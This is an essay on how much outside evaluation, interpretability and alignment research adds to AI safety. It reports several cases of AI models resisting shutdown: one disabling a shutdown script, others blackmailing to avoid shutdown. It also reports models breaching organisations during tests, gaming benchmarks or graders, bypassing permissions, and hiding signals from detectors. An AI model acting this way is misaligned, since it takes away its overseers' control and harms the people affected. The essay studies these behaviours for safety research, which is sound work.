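Even if a company builds a good test, outsiders may not be able to use it. Axios reports that the networking company Cisco developed an internal benchmark because it could not find a good way to measure its new security models. This supports the claim that companies build what they need, but a government cannot use Cisco's internal benchmark to check another developer's model, and a customer cannot easily tell whether Cisco made the benchmark too easy.

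A company also knows the questions in any test it writes itself. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training their models on it. An outside group can withhold its questions until the model is finished, which makes this kind of cheating much harder.

Several organisations have released tools that anyone can use:

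| Tool | Purpose | Built by | Now maintained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Building and running evaluations | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| Inspect Evals | Ready-made evaluations that run on Inspect | UK AI Security Institute and partners | Generality Labs |
| Petri | Searching for many kinds of misaligned behaviour | Anthropic | Meridian Labs |
| Bloom | Testing one chosen behaviour in depth | Anthropic | Anthropic |
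| Docent | Analysing what AI agents did during a test | Transluce | Transluce |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* provides parts that most evaluations need, such as ways to give a model tools, hold a conversation with it and have another model grade its answers. It is free software, and the institute was still releasing new versions in September 2026. JJ Allaire, who created it, said in a statement from the institute that he wanted governments, researchers and companies to have a common technical foundation. He reported contributions from hundreds of users. METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built its own open-source platform on top of it. In June 2026, the institute also began releasing parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

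AI companies would have had testing software without Inspect, but that software would not necessarily have helped METR or a government. METR would have had to write more software itself or find another public tool. Hobbyists can also supply replacements. One person who replied to *What's the deal with evals* had written eight evaluations without funding, mostly out of curiosity.

Petri is better evidence that companies would do the work anyway. It uses AI agents to hold many test conversations with a model and look for problems such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic released it in October 2025 after using it on its own models and in a joint project with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 added scenarios, along with measures to stop models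 from noticing the test, and reports that the UK AI Security Institute had adopted the tool. If an outside group had been halfway through building something similar, its work would have lost much of its counterfactual value when Petri came out. Petri is also a counterexample to the idea that companies only test for qualities that help sell their models, because deception is one of the problems that matter most to people worried about losing control of AI.

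Anthropic later gave the project to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit that Allaire founded. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it would probably have kept some version running anyway. The nonprofit provides a version that other developers and governments can use without relying on a company they are testing or competing with, which Anthropic could not provide alone. The handover also included an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says makes tests more realistic by running a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in normal use.

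Besides tools, evaluators need adequate access to the models. Some testers told Axios that companies now gave them days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed these problems to access being voluntary, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. New tests do not solve these problems, and a larger test can make them worse.

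Better tooling can still help. Suppose a test suite needs 200,000 requests to a model and the company allows 1,000 an hour, so the suite takes more than eight days. Software that gets an equally precise result from a quarter of the requests would finish in about two days, which could allow evaluators to test the model before its release instead of after. Such a tool would help the evaluators Axios describes much more than another set of questions they have no time to run.

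### Counting the benefit in months

The value of an outside evaluation tool depends partly on when an AI company would have built an equivalent one. If the company would have released its own six months later, the outside tool still provides six months of benefit.

Suppose a tool is useful for L months before models outgrow it. A company's replacement would arrive after T months and provide a fraction q of the same benefit. The months gained are then:

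**months gained = T + (1 − q) × (L − T)**

The first term covers the time before the replacement arrives. The second covers the benefit that the replacement would not provide afterwards, for example because the company keeps it private. Dividing the months gained by L gives 1 − s. The table assumes a tool with a useful life of 24 months, an 80% chance of success and a total benefit of 1, as in the earlier example, and ignores harmful side effects.

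| Company's tool arrives after | Its benefit compared with the outside tool | Months gained | s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Equal | 2 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 6 months | Equal | 6 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 6 months | Half | 15 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 24 months | Equal | 24 | 0 | 0.80 |

The interpretability project in the earlier example had a value of 0.30, and the evaluation tool must gain nine months to match it. If a company finished an equally good tool after six months, the evaluation tool would fall short. But if outsiders could get only half the benefit from the company's version, the evaluation tool would be the better project. So in this example, whether governments and other evaluators can use a company's tool matters as much as when the company finishes it.

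A test can stop being useful quickly. Leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, when it first appeared. By early 2025, OpenAI had reported 25% for its o3 model. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. A short useful life does not by itself reduce the months gained by building a test early. If models became too capable for the tool in the example after eight months instead of 24, an outsider with a six-month lead would still gain six months, and the company's version would be useful for only two.

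The value of having a tool six months before a company builds its own depends on when it is needed. If the company is about to release an unusually dangerous model in the fourth month, the early tool could affect the decision. If the dangerous model comes a year later, the company's own tool will be ready, and the lead helps only if early results have already changed a law or a company's habits. Companies promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors will need tools when they start, so a public tool that is ready then may be more useful than the same tool a year later.

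It's also easy to overstate how much sooner an outsider can provide a tool, because the benefit starts only when other people can use it. If an outsider needs five months to build the tool and a company would have released its own version six months after the outsider decided to start, the outsider's work makes the tool available only one month sooner, even if the outsider had the idea long before the company did.

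### What AI coding agents change

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with limited supervision, let everyone build evaluation tools faster. How this changes the number of months gained when an outsider builds a tool before an AI company does depends on why the outsider would have finished first.

Suppose an outsider can build a tool in four months, while a company would wait four months before making it a priority and then take six months to build it. The outsider finishes in month 4 and the company in month 10, so the outsider's work makes the tool available six months sooner. If agents halve the building time for both, they finish in months 2 and 7, and the lead is five months. If agents cut the building time to a tenth, the lead is 4.2 months, most of which comes from the outsider starting earlier.

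The outsider also needs much less time for each tool. In this example, the gain per month of work rises from 1.5 months to 2.5, and then to 10.5. Faster software development could therefore make a person who chooses good projects more productive, even though each tool has a shorter lead. The lead would disappear if the company also stopped waiting to build the tool. Companies postpone some tools because their engineers are busy, but that matters less when an agent can do most of the work in an afternoon.

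People who mainly turn a clear specification into code have the most to lose from coding agents. An agent can write the software for the cybersecurity benchmark that EquiStamp discussed, but the information about unpublished flaws would cost just as much. Open Philanthropy wanted new benchmarks to show that high scores correspond to strong real-world performance, and in many cases to compare models with both professionals and novices. Someone has to recruit those people and decide whether a task represents the danger. The evaluator also needs access to the model.

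Reviewing code may also become a larger part of the work. With *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, a release of the collection of ready-made evaluations, the nonprofit Generality Labs accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report problems and upload records of evaluations for the maintainers to examine. This would make sense if checking contributions now takes more effort than writing them. Evaluators also face a new problem of independence. If they use a company's model to write tests for its successor, they have to make sure the model didn't write weak ones.

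Agents can also be part of the evaluation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said it built Petri because modern AI systems behave in too many different ways for researchers to test them all by hand. Once such a tool exists, a person may add more by finding an important behaviour it misses than by slightly improving it.

### The case for safety products

Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts in *The case for AGI safety products* that some safety work is profitable, but concludes from this that people who care about extreme risks should start companies that sell tools for evaluating, monitoring and understanding AI systems. His examples include Goodfire for interpretability and Irregular for security evaluations. He thinks companies could also have built Inspect and Docent, which came from organisations that do not seek a profit.

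His case depends on customers wanting tools that are close enough to those that reduce extreme risk. A bank may buy monitoring software to stop an AI agent from leaking private data, and a developer could adapt the same methods to catch an agent trying to escape its control. Selling to many customers would also provide more data about real failures than a small research group could collect. The market could be very large if AI becomes a large part of the economy. Hobbhahn compares it with computer security, which he puts at 5–10% of the information technology market.

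The longer version of *The case for AGI safety products* answers the objection that someone else would capture this market. A product can be profitable without being obvious enough for anyone to build it soon, and Hobbhahn expects the market to take years to appear by default. Companies that care only about profit would also struggle to hire the few people who understand these risks, and would tend to act only after failures happen, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. This is the last row of the table above, where the replacement arrives so late that s falls to 0.

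Skade and Hobbhahn therefore disagree mainly about timing. Skade warns about work that companies might do within months, whereas Hobbhahn is thinking of markets that would otherwise take years to develop. Both could be right about different tools. But when Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), it reported quickly growing demand for its evaluations. The Hugging Face incident has probably increased demand since. Growing demand strengthens the business case but weakens the claim that nobody else would enter the market.

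Hobbhahn also has a financial interest in the argument, and he acknowledges the danger of motivated reasoning. A company might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, then find that developers will pay more for capability tests or practice tasks for training their models. Each step could seem justified because it brings in money for safety work. He calls this "getting pulled sideways". One reader replied that successful start-ups often change direction, and a company with money and staff can build the safer product later. That is possible, but the company will still need a reason to return to the less profitable product.

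If a safety product can make money, investors may fund it, in which case a donation adds little. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for proposals from for-profit companies. A founder with rare expertise could still have a large effect if the company would otherwise probably be started by people who know less about catastrophic risk, or not be started for several years.

### Does the same argument apply to interpretability and alignment training?

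The commercial argument applies beyond evaluations. Skade's example of safety work that a company would do anyway is training models not to take harmful actions, which is alignment research. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files, so every developer has a reason to work on this. The honesty training that Li and colleagues tested needed very little data, so a company could copy such a method quickly once it saw a use for it, and might have found something similar by itself.

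Interpretability also has commercial uses. Google had an obvious reason to develop its cheap probes for detecting cyberattack requests. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, which Hobbhahn lists among the products that could attract investment. A cheaper misuse detector may therefore have a replacement share as high as that of an ordinary evaluation tool. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that AI companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done. Outsiders in any of these areas will probably find a company working on something similar.

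Replacement is less likely when the work has no customer yet. Companies have more reason to pay for a detector they can install next month than for a complete explanation of how a neural network works or a mathematical theory about AI systems far more capable than people. Hobbhahn thinks such theoretical work should stay outside for-profit companies, because pressure to find customers would push researchers towards something else. A low replacement share does not by itself make these projects valuable, since they may also be very unlikely to succeed.

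Evaluations differ from the other two kinds of work in some ways that raise their replacement share and others that lower it. Companies have unusually strong reasons to supply them. The EU's AI Act requires some evaluations, but no comparable rule requires a developer to explain its model's internal computations. Capability tests also help companies improve and advertise their products. Competent engineers can often reproduce a standard test in weeks, whereas a new alignment method may depend on an idea that nobody else has had.

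The value of an evaluation depends partly on who runs it. A training method that makes models more honest works equally well whether OpenAI or an outsider discovers it, but if OpenAI tests its own model and announces that it is safe, the public learns less than it would from an equally good test by someone with no stake in the result. OpenAI cannot create that independence by hiring more staff to run more tests. The replacement share is therefore likely to be high for an outside copy of a company's standard capability test, and much lower for a test that a regulator can run without the company's help.

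## What does interpretability research add to safety?

Interpretability researchers compete with simpler methods as well as with AI companies' own teams. If someone can find out why a model misbehaved by reading its output and changing the prompt, an explanation based on the model's internals adds little, whoever produces it. In the formula for comparing projects, the benefit b of an interpretability project should therefore include only what the best simpler method would not have provided.

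Researchers hope to reduce risk through interpretability in four main ways, and each has an alternative of this kind:

| Use | What interpretability offers | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden aims | Searching a model's activations for signs of a goal it conceals | Questioning the model and testing it in many situations |
| Explaining failures | Tracing which internal representations led to a bad action | Reading the model's written reasoning and editing the prompt |
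| Monitoring | Running a probe on activations while people use the model | Having a second model read the conversation |
| Changing behaviour | Strengthening or removing a representation inside the model | Rewriting the prompt or training the model further |

Interpretability has its clearest advantage so far in monitoring, because probes like Google's cost very little to run. The evidence for its other uses is more mixed.

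### Amodei's case for urgency

The best-known argument for working on interpretability now is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Developers train AI models instead of programming their behaviour, so nobody can say precisely why a model chose one answer over another. Amodei thinks this makes deception especially hard to deal with. Testing a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to catch it lying, much like trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

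His optimism came from recent progress. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers found that a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into a few active components, could recover many of these concepts, which they call features. Anthropic identified more than 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, although Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. When the company strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers also traced a few chains of features, such as the one that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

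Anthropic also tried using these methods to find flaws in models. One team deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

Amodei wants to be able to give a model something like a brain scan, which would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" that this will be possible within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

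Suppose a reliable scan is equally likely to arrive in any month between April 2030 and April 2035. Work that brings it forward by a month adds about 1.7 percentage points (one in 60) to the chance that it is ready for a dangerous system that arrives in 2032. If the system arrives in 2027, the same work makes no difference. The case for urgency then depends on partial progress being useful, and Amodei argues that each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. His argument also doesn't depend entirely on a fixed date, because he wanted governments to restrict chip exports partly to gain a year or two for this research.

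Amodei encouraged academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability because much of it needs little computing power. He also said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which suggests companies would pay for some of the research anyway.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse engineer neural networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it hoped would translate any activation into concepts people could understand. It measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activations. The accuracy improved, but some error always remained, and the researchers could not say how small it had to be for the method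 to be useful.

Researchers learned more when they tried to use the features. They had predicted that a probe built on a few understandable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Using the features to make models forget particular knowledge also worked poorly. The features were better for finding things nobody had been looking for. In one project, researchers studying invented facts found features that seemed to indicate whether the model had information about a person or thing. By altering these features, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or claim not to know the answer to an easy question.

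*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that sparse autoencoders are useful, but not enough to justify how much work the field has put into them. The paper predicts that completely reverse engineering models will get harder as they spend longer reasoning and use more tools. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, so the experiment may not show what the part normally does.

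The team now starts from a goal that would matter for future AI systems, then looks for a task on current models that would show progress towards it. If the goal is to find hidden aims, one group can train a known aim into a model and another can try to discover it. The researchers ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. A lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss strategic deception. They also allow time for curiosity-driven projects, but aim to check after about two weeks whether each has produced anything they can test.

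They also recommend spending a few days on simple methods before building anything complicated. A case of apparent resistance to shutdown shows why. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer environment when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They never needed to examine its activations. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

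Other problems do call for access to a model's internals. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. They succeeded by suppressing, during training, the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. The team also could think of no method likely to work better than steering for countering a model's evaluation awareness, although steering with a direction computed from a single pair of prompts was more effective than steering with sparse autoencoders.

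The team says its claim is about marginal value. It wants some researchers to keep pursuing basic science, but thinks curiosity already attracts more people to it than its value justifies, so the next person should probably do something more practical. The team finds it hard to tell how crowded complete reverse engineering is. It also describes an exception to its advice, Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which explores freely and uses practical tasks mainly to check its findings at the end. Lindsey's team has early access to new models, so it is more likely to find something important by exploring.

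### The case for understanding models completely

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied two days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and ambitious interpretability to using a debugger, which often lets a programmer see at once that several assumptions were wrong. He expects the ambitious approach to matter most when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, for example if a scheming model behaved just like an honest one. Knowing why a safety method works would also help researchers predict whether it will still work on a very different future system.

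Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does have good ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanation and check whether the model still performs as well. All existing methods score zero on the strictest of these tests, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

He also points to progress. In 2022, researchers studied how a small model decides which of two people's names should come next in a sentence. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team had to train new models with very few internal connections, and it is still uncertain whether the technique can explain existing models. Gao hopes to produce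 a fully understandable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and then apply the lessons to GPT-2.

One reader objected that the goal may be impossible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and being certain that nothing hidden changes the answer requires accounting for all of it. If a good approximation is enough, it is unclear how ambitious the work still is. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that practical methods stop working when developers rely on them too heavily. A model rewarded in training for not triggering a detector may learn to hide the signal. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause of the problem instead.

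Researchers also disagree about whether projects can be chosen by their expected benefits. In response to Nanda's team, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. This is a fair point about the largest discoveries, but it doesn't help a funder tell a future breakthrough from a project that will lead nowhere. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more narrowly that comparing every method with simpler ones selects for work that beats them, whether or not it increases understanding. A funder who accepts this might support a few ambitious projects and judge them by Gao's tests, while still requiring tools meant for immediate use to beat simpler methods.

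### Do the tools help to predict behaviour?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of that comparison. It measures whether interpretability tools help someone predict how a model will respond to a changed prompt. A correct explanation of a model's behaviour should make such predictions easier.

A system called CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Another AI model looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then does 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate AI judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

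In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain some animation code. The function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

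The researchers turned thousands of these experiments into yes-or-no questions. The answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. Renaming the inputs changed the error rate by 83 points, so that answer was "yes". The "no" cases were hard to dismiss because the agent had thought each of those edits promising enough to try.

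Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the answers. In the basic condition, it saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the others, it could also query one of three tools up to five times:

- A sparse autoencoder, which lists the most active features at chosen points in the text.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary prose.
- An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

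None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both Gemma and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead of Claude. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools sometimes provided relevant information. In the animation example, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Claude identify the misleading names. But these successes were offset by cases where a tool missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but Claude could already see these in the conversation, and the outputs hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's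 output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

This was surprising because all three tools had done well in earlier tests, in which some researchers trained a model to have a secret and others tried to find it. A planted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something already in the prompt, and it doesn't stand out in this way. A tool's success at finding planted secrets is therefore weak evidence that it can explain behaviour that arose naturally.

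The test is only a proxy for the situations in which people most need these tools. Anyone able to run the model could make the edit and see what happened, but a real safety investigation may have no clean experiment to run. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding errors or odd choices in a short story, whereas a model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. The test also excluded methods that alter a model's activations, since these would come close to running the experiment itself. No one knows how many of the edits were predictable at all.

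Even with these limits, the result is not reassuring. If a tool cannot explain simple mistakes whose causes can be checked, there is less reason to trust its explanations when nobody can check them. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or did the research through its fellowship programme, apply this to Anthropic's safety reports. Such a report might include the claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently had it regarded the bypass as illegitimate. The researchers now treat such causal claims as suggestive at most when they rest on these tools. They also point out that most case studies in these reports do not show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

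### Reading what a model is ready to say

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a new method that CHIVE did not test. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it refers to a small amount of information that many parts of the brain can use at once, while most processing remains unconscious.

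For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the activations at the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later on. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix, J. A model already has another matrix, W, that converts its final activations into a score for every word or word fragment it can produce. For an activation h in an earlier layer, the method, which they call the Jacobian lens, calculates:

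**scores = W × normalise(J × h)**

In an average context, the activation would make the model more likely to output the highest-scoring words at some point. Averaging matters because an activation can affect the next word in one prompt without representing a concept the model could report.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such replacements put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

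They then divided the model's ordinary representation of each concept into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens can also show computations that never appear in the output. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

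The main safety use would be to detect what a model leaves unsaid. In alignment tests, the lens showed words related to manipulation, leverage and panic when the model's text did not mention them, and it sometimes showed that the model had recognised the test as fictional. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The method also gave the researchers an idea for a new kind of training, in which a model learns to state ethical principles if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The trained model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the corresponding concepts from its activations.

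These researchers tested the readings by changing activations and observing the effect, which gives stronger evidence of causation than a description of an activation does. But those interventions mostly show that the lens finds what a model can report, not that an investigator using it would predict the model's behaviour better than one who reads the transcript carefully. The model that wrote malicious code had also been specially trained to do so, and CHIVE showed how misleading success on such models can be. Unless researchers use an extension, the lens is limited to concepts that correspond to single words or fragments. It also reads only a small part of the activations, and a harmful habit that needs no complex reasoning might not appear in that part.

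Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) drew on several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and Dehaene and Naccache's questions led to some changes in the work. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, so their scrutiny tests the comparison with the brain more than the lens's usefulness to a safety team. Anthropic has also published readings from openly available models, which should help other groups test that usefulness.

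### What remains of the 2023 critique

Many of the doubts behind the pragmatic turn predate it. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. At the time, much of the research explained small parts of small models. Three years of further work have answered some of his objections and strengthened others.

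Segerie's broadest claim was too strong. Google's probes are one counterexample, and companies also use internal representations when they test new models for misaligned behaviour. But his claim has held up well for explaining failures. Reading the model's reasoning was enough in the shutdown case, and the tools added nothing in CHIVE. Segerie expected that a model would have to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, and that monitoring this text would be easier than inspecting activations. The shutdown case supports him, but only for models whose written reasoning is honest and readable.

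Segerie also thought that auditing a model for deception was far out of reach. That objection is weaker now that researchers have repeatedly found aims planted in models, but they have not shown that they can reliably find an aim that a model developed by itself and has reason to hide. Segerie quoted a further argument, which nobody has answered, that a model might never have thought about seizing power but still be disposed to do so if it had the chance. Its activations would then contain no plan to find, so methods that read current activations would not solve the problem.

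He especially criticised the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that recognises guns does not make a model dangerous, and dangerous abilities such as hacking combine many harmless features. Later research has mostly avoided this objection instead of answering it. Nanda's team no longer aims for a complete account, and Gurnee and colleagues look for a small set of representations that matter for reasoning.

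Another complaint was that interpretability predicted little and explained phenomena after people had discovered them in other ways. Some predictions have since succeeded. Nanda and others found a single direction in several models' activations that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. This implied that removing the direction would make the models comply, and it did. CHIVE suggests that predicting ordinary behaviour is still much harder. Segerie also worried that better understanding could speed up AI development and that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. At one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability.

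Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed with Segerie's way of judging the field. He replied under the post that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is still the best reason to fund work whose use is unclear, though it applies equally to ambitious research in other areas of safety.

### New methods, validation or application

How much another person adds to interpretability depends heavily on whether they would invent methods, check existing ones or apply them to the most advanced models. The greatest shortage seems to be in checking. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field is held back mainly by a lack of criteria for judging whether its findings support real decisions, and less by a lack of new methods. Some existing methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights,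 which have learned nothing.

A good negative result can redirect many people. Suppose 30 researchers are improving a tool that does not help with its intended task. If one person spends two years on a validation project that persuades ten of them to move to something better a year earlier, the project frees ten years of work. A second study with the same conclusion would free much less, so this advantage will shrink as more people do such studies. For now, there is still plenty to check, including the Jacobian lens and tools that alter activations. Checking is also fairly cheap, since a complete CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 and the team released its data and code. The data can help to improve methods as well as test them. Models trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8.

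Applying interpretability to advanced models could reduce risk sooner, but few people can do it because it requires access to a new model's activations, and often its training data, before release. Someone inside an AI company or an approved outside evaluator may therefore achieve much more than an equally skilled researcher without access. Investigating whether a model's apparent good behaviour is genuine is probably less likely to be done anyway than building misuse probes, because companies have less commercial reason to spend weeks on it. Even a small contribution could be useful, such as adding a comparison with what the transcript alone shows to each case study in a safety report.

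New methods have the widest range of possible outcomes. None of the tools in CHIVE could reliably explain natural behaviour, so a method that did would be far more valuable than another study confirming that existing tools can't. But experience with sparse autoencoders suggests that many researchers can spend a long time on a promising technique before anyone finds out how useful it is. A new project is a better bet if the people proposing it can name a task that simpler methods fail, or one of Gao's stricter tests, and say what result would make them stop.

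## What does alignment research add, and does the answer depend on how hard alignment is?

Alignment researchers try to work out how to train models not to misbehave. Their work can reduce risk more directly than evaluations or interpretability, because developers who understand why a model misbehaves still have to train it differently. But how much another researcher adds depends on which problems remain and whether anyone can tell when they have solved one.

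### Three kinds of alignment research

Some alignment researchers improve the behaviour of current models. In 2025, many leading models blackmailed people in test scenarios to prevent their own shutdown. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, describes the company's remedy in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Anthropic made example responses for its models to imitate, new scenarios for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and synthetic data for the system that assigns the rewards. This kind of behaviour fell to almost zero in the company's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

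Others look for ways to supervise systems more capable than their overseers, a field known as scalable oversight. Since such systems mostly don't exist yet, researchers often let a weak model play the part of the human. The weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model learns from them. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

**gap recovered = (result with weak supervision − weak model's result) / (strong model's best result − weak model's result)**

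Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model would answer 80% correctly if trained on perfect labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave AI agents the problem of closing this gap. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

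Theoretical researchers ask what an aligned system would be like and whether any training method could reliably produce one. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed a problem they called "eliciting latent knowledge", in which an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief puts a photograph in front of the camera and takes the diamond. An aligned system that knew about the theft would report it. But people reward answers that look right to them, so while the camera works, a system that reports what it knows earns the same rewards as one that reports what a viewer would believe. The two systems give different answers only after someone tampers with the camera, and by then people can't tell which answer is true. Other theoretical work, such as attempts to define agency precisely, is even further from experiment.

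### Repairing faults as well as finding them

The main argument for favouring alignment research is that a test can reveal a fault but can't repair it. In the earlier example with 100 dangerous models, the test detected 70 and developers held back 35. Even a perfect test would have stopped only 50, because developers acted on half of the alarms. Now suppose every developer adopts a training method that removes the danger from 40 of the 100 models. If developers still acted on half of the alarms, the original test would stop 21 of the remaining 60, so 61 models would be either repaired or held back, up from 35. The training method also delays no safe models, and developers can still release the models it repairs.

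Anthropic's experience shows why repair matters. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company's models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Those tests may show whether the next model has the same fault, but making the fault less harmful would require changing the model or its surroundings.

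Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive models. It has some evidence that new training environments caused the improvement, and thinks they did, but it could not find a single root cause of the incidents. The case therefore suggests that such problems can be repaired, but it doesn't show that Anthropic knows exactly which repair worked.

### Weak feedback and uncertain transfer

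Researchers who make AI more capable can train a model, measure its score and try again. Alignment researchers most need to know whether a powerful system would cause serious harm if it had the chance, and they can't test that safely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that they must rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. Scientists have often made such judgements badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. A similar mistake about alignment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone corrected it.

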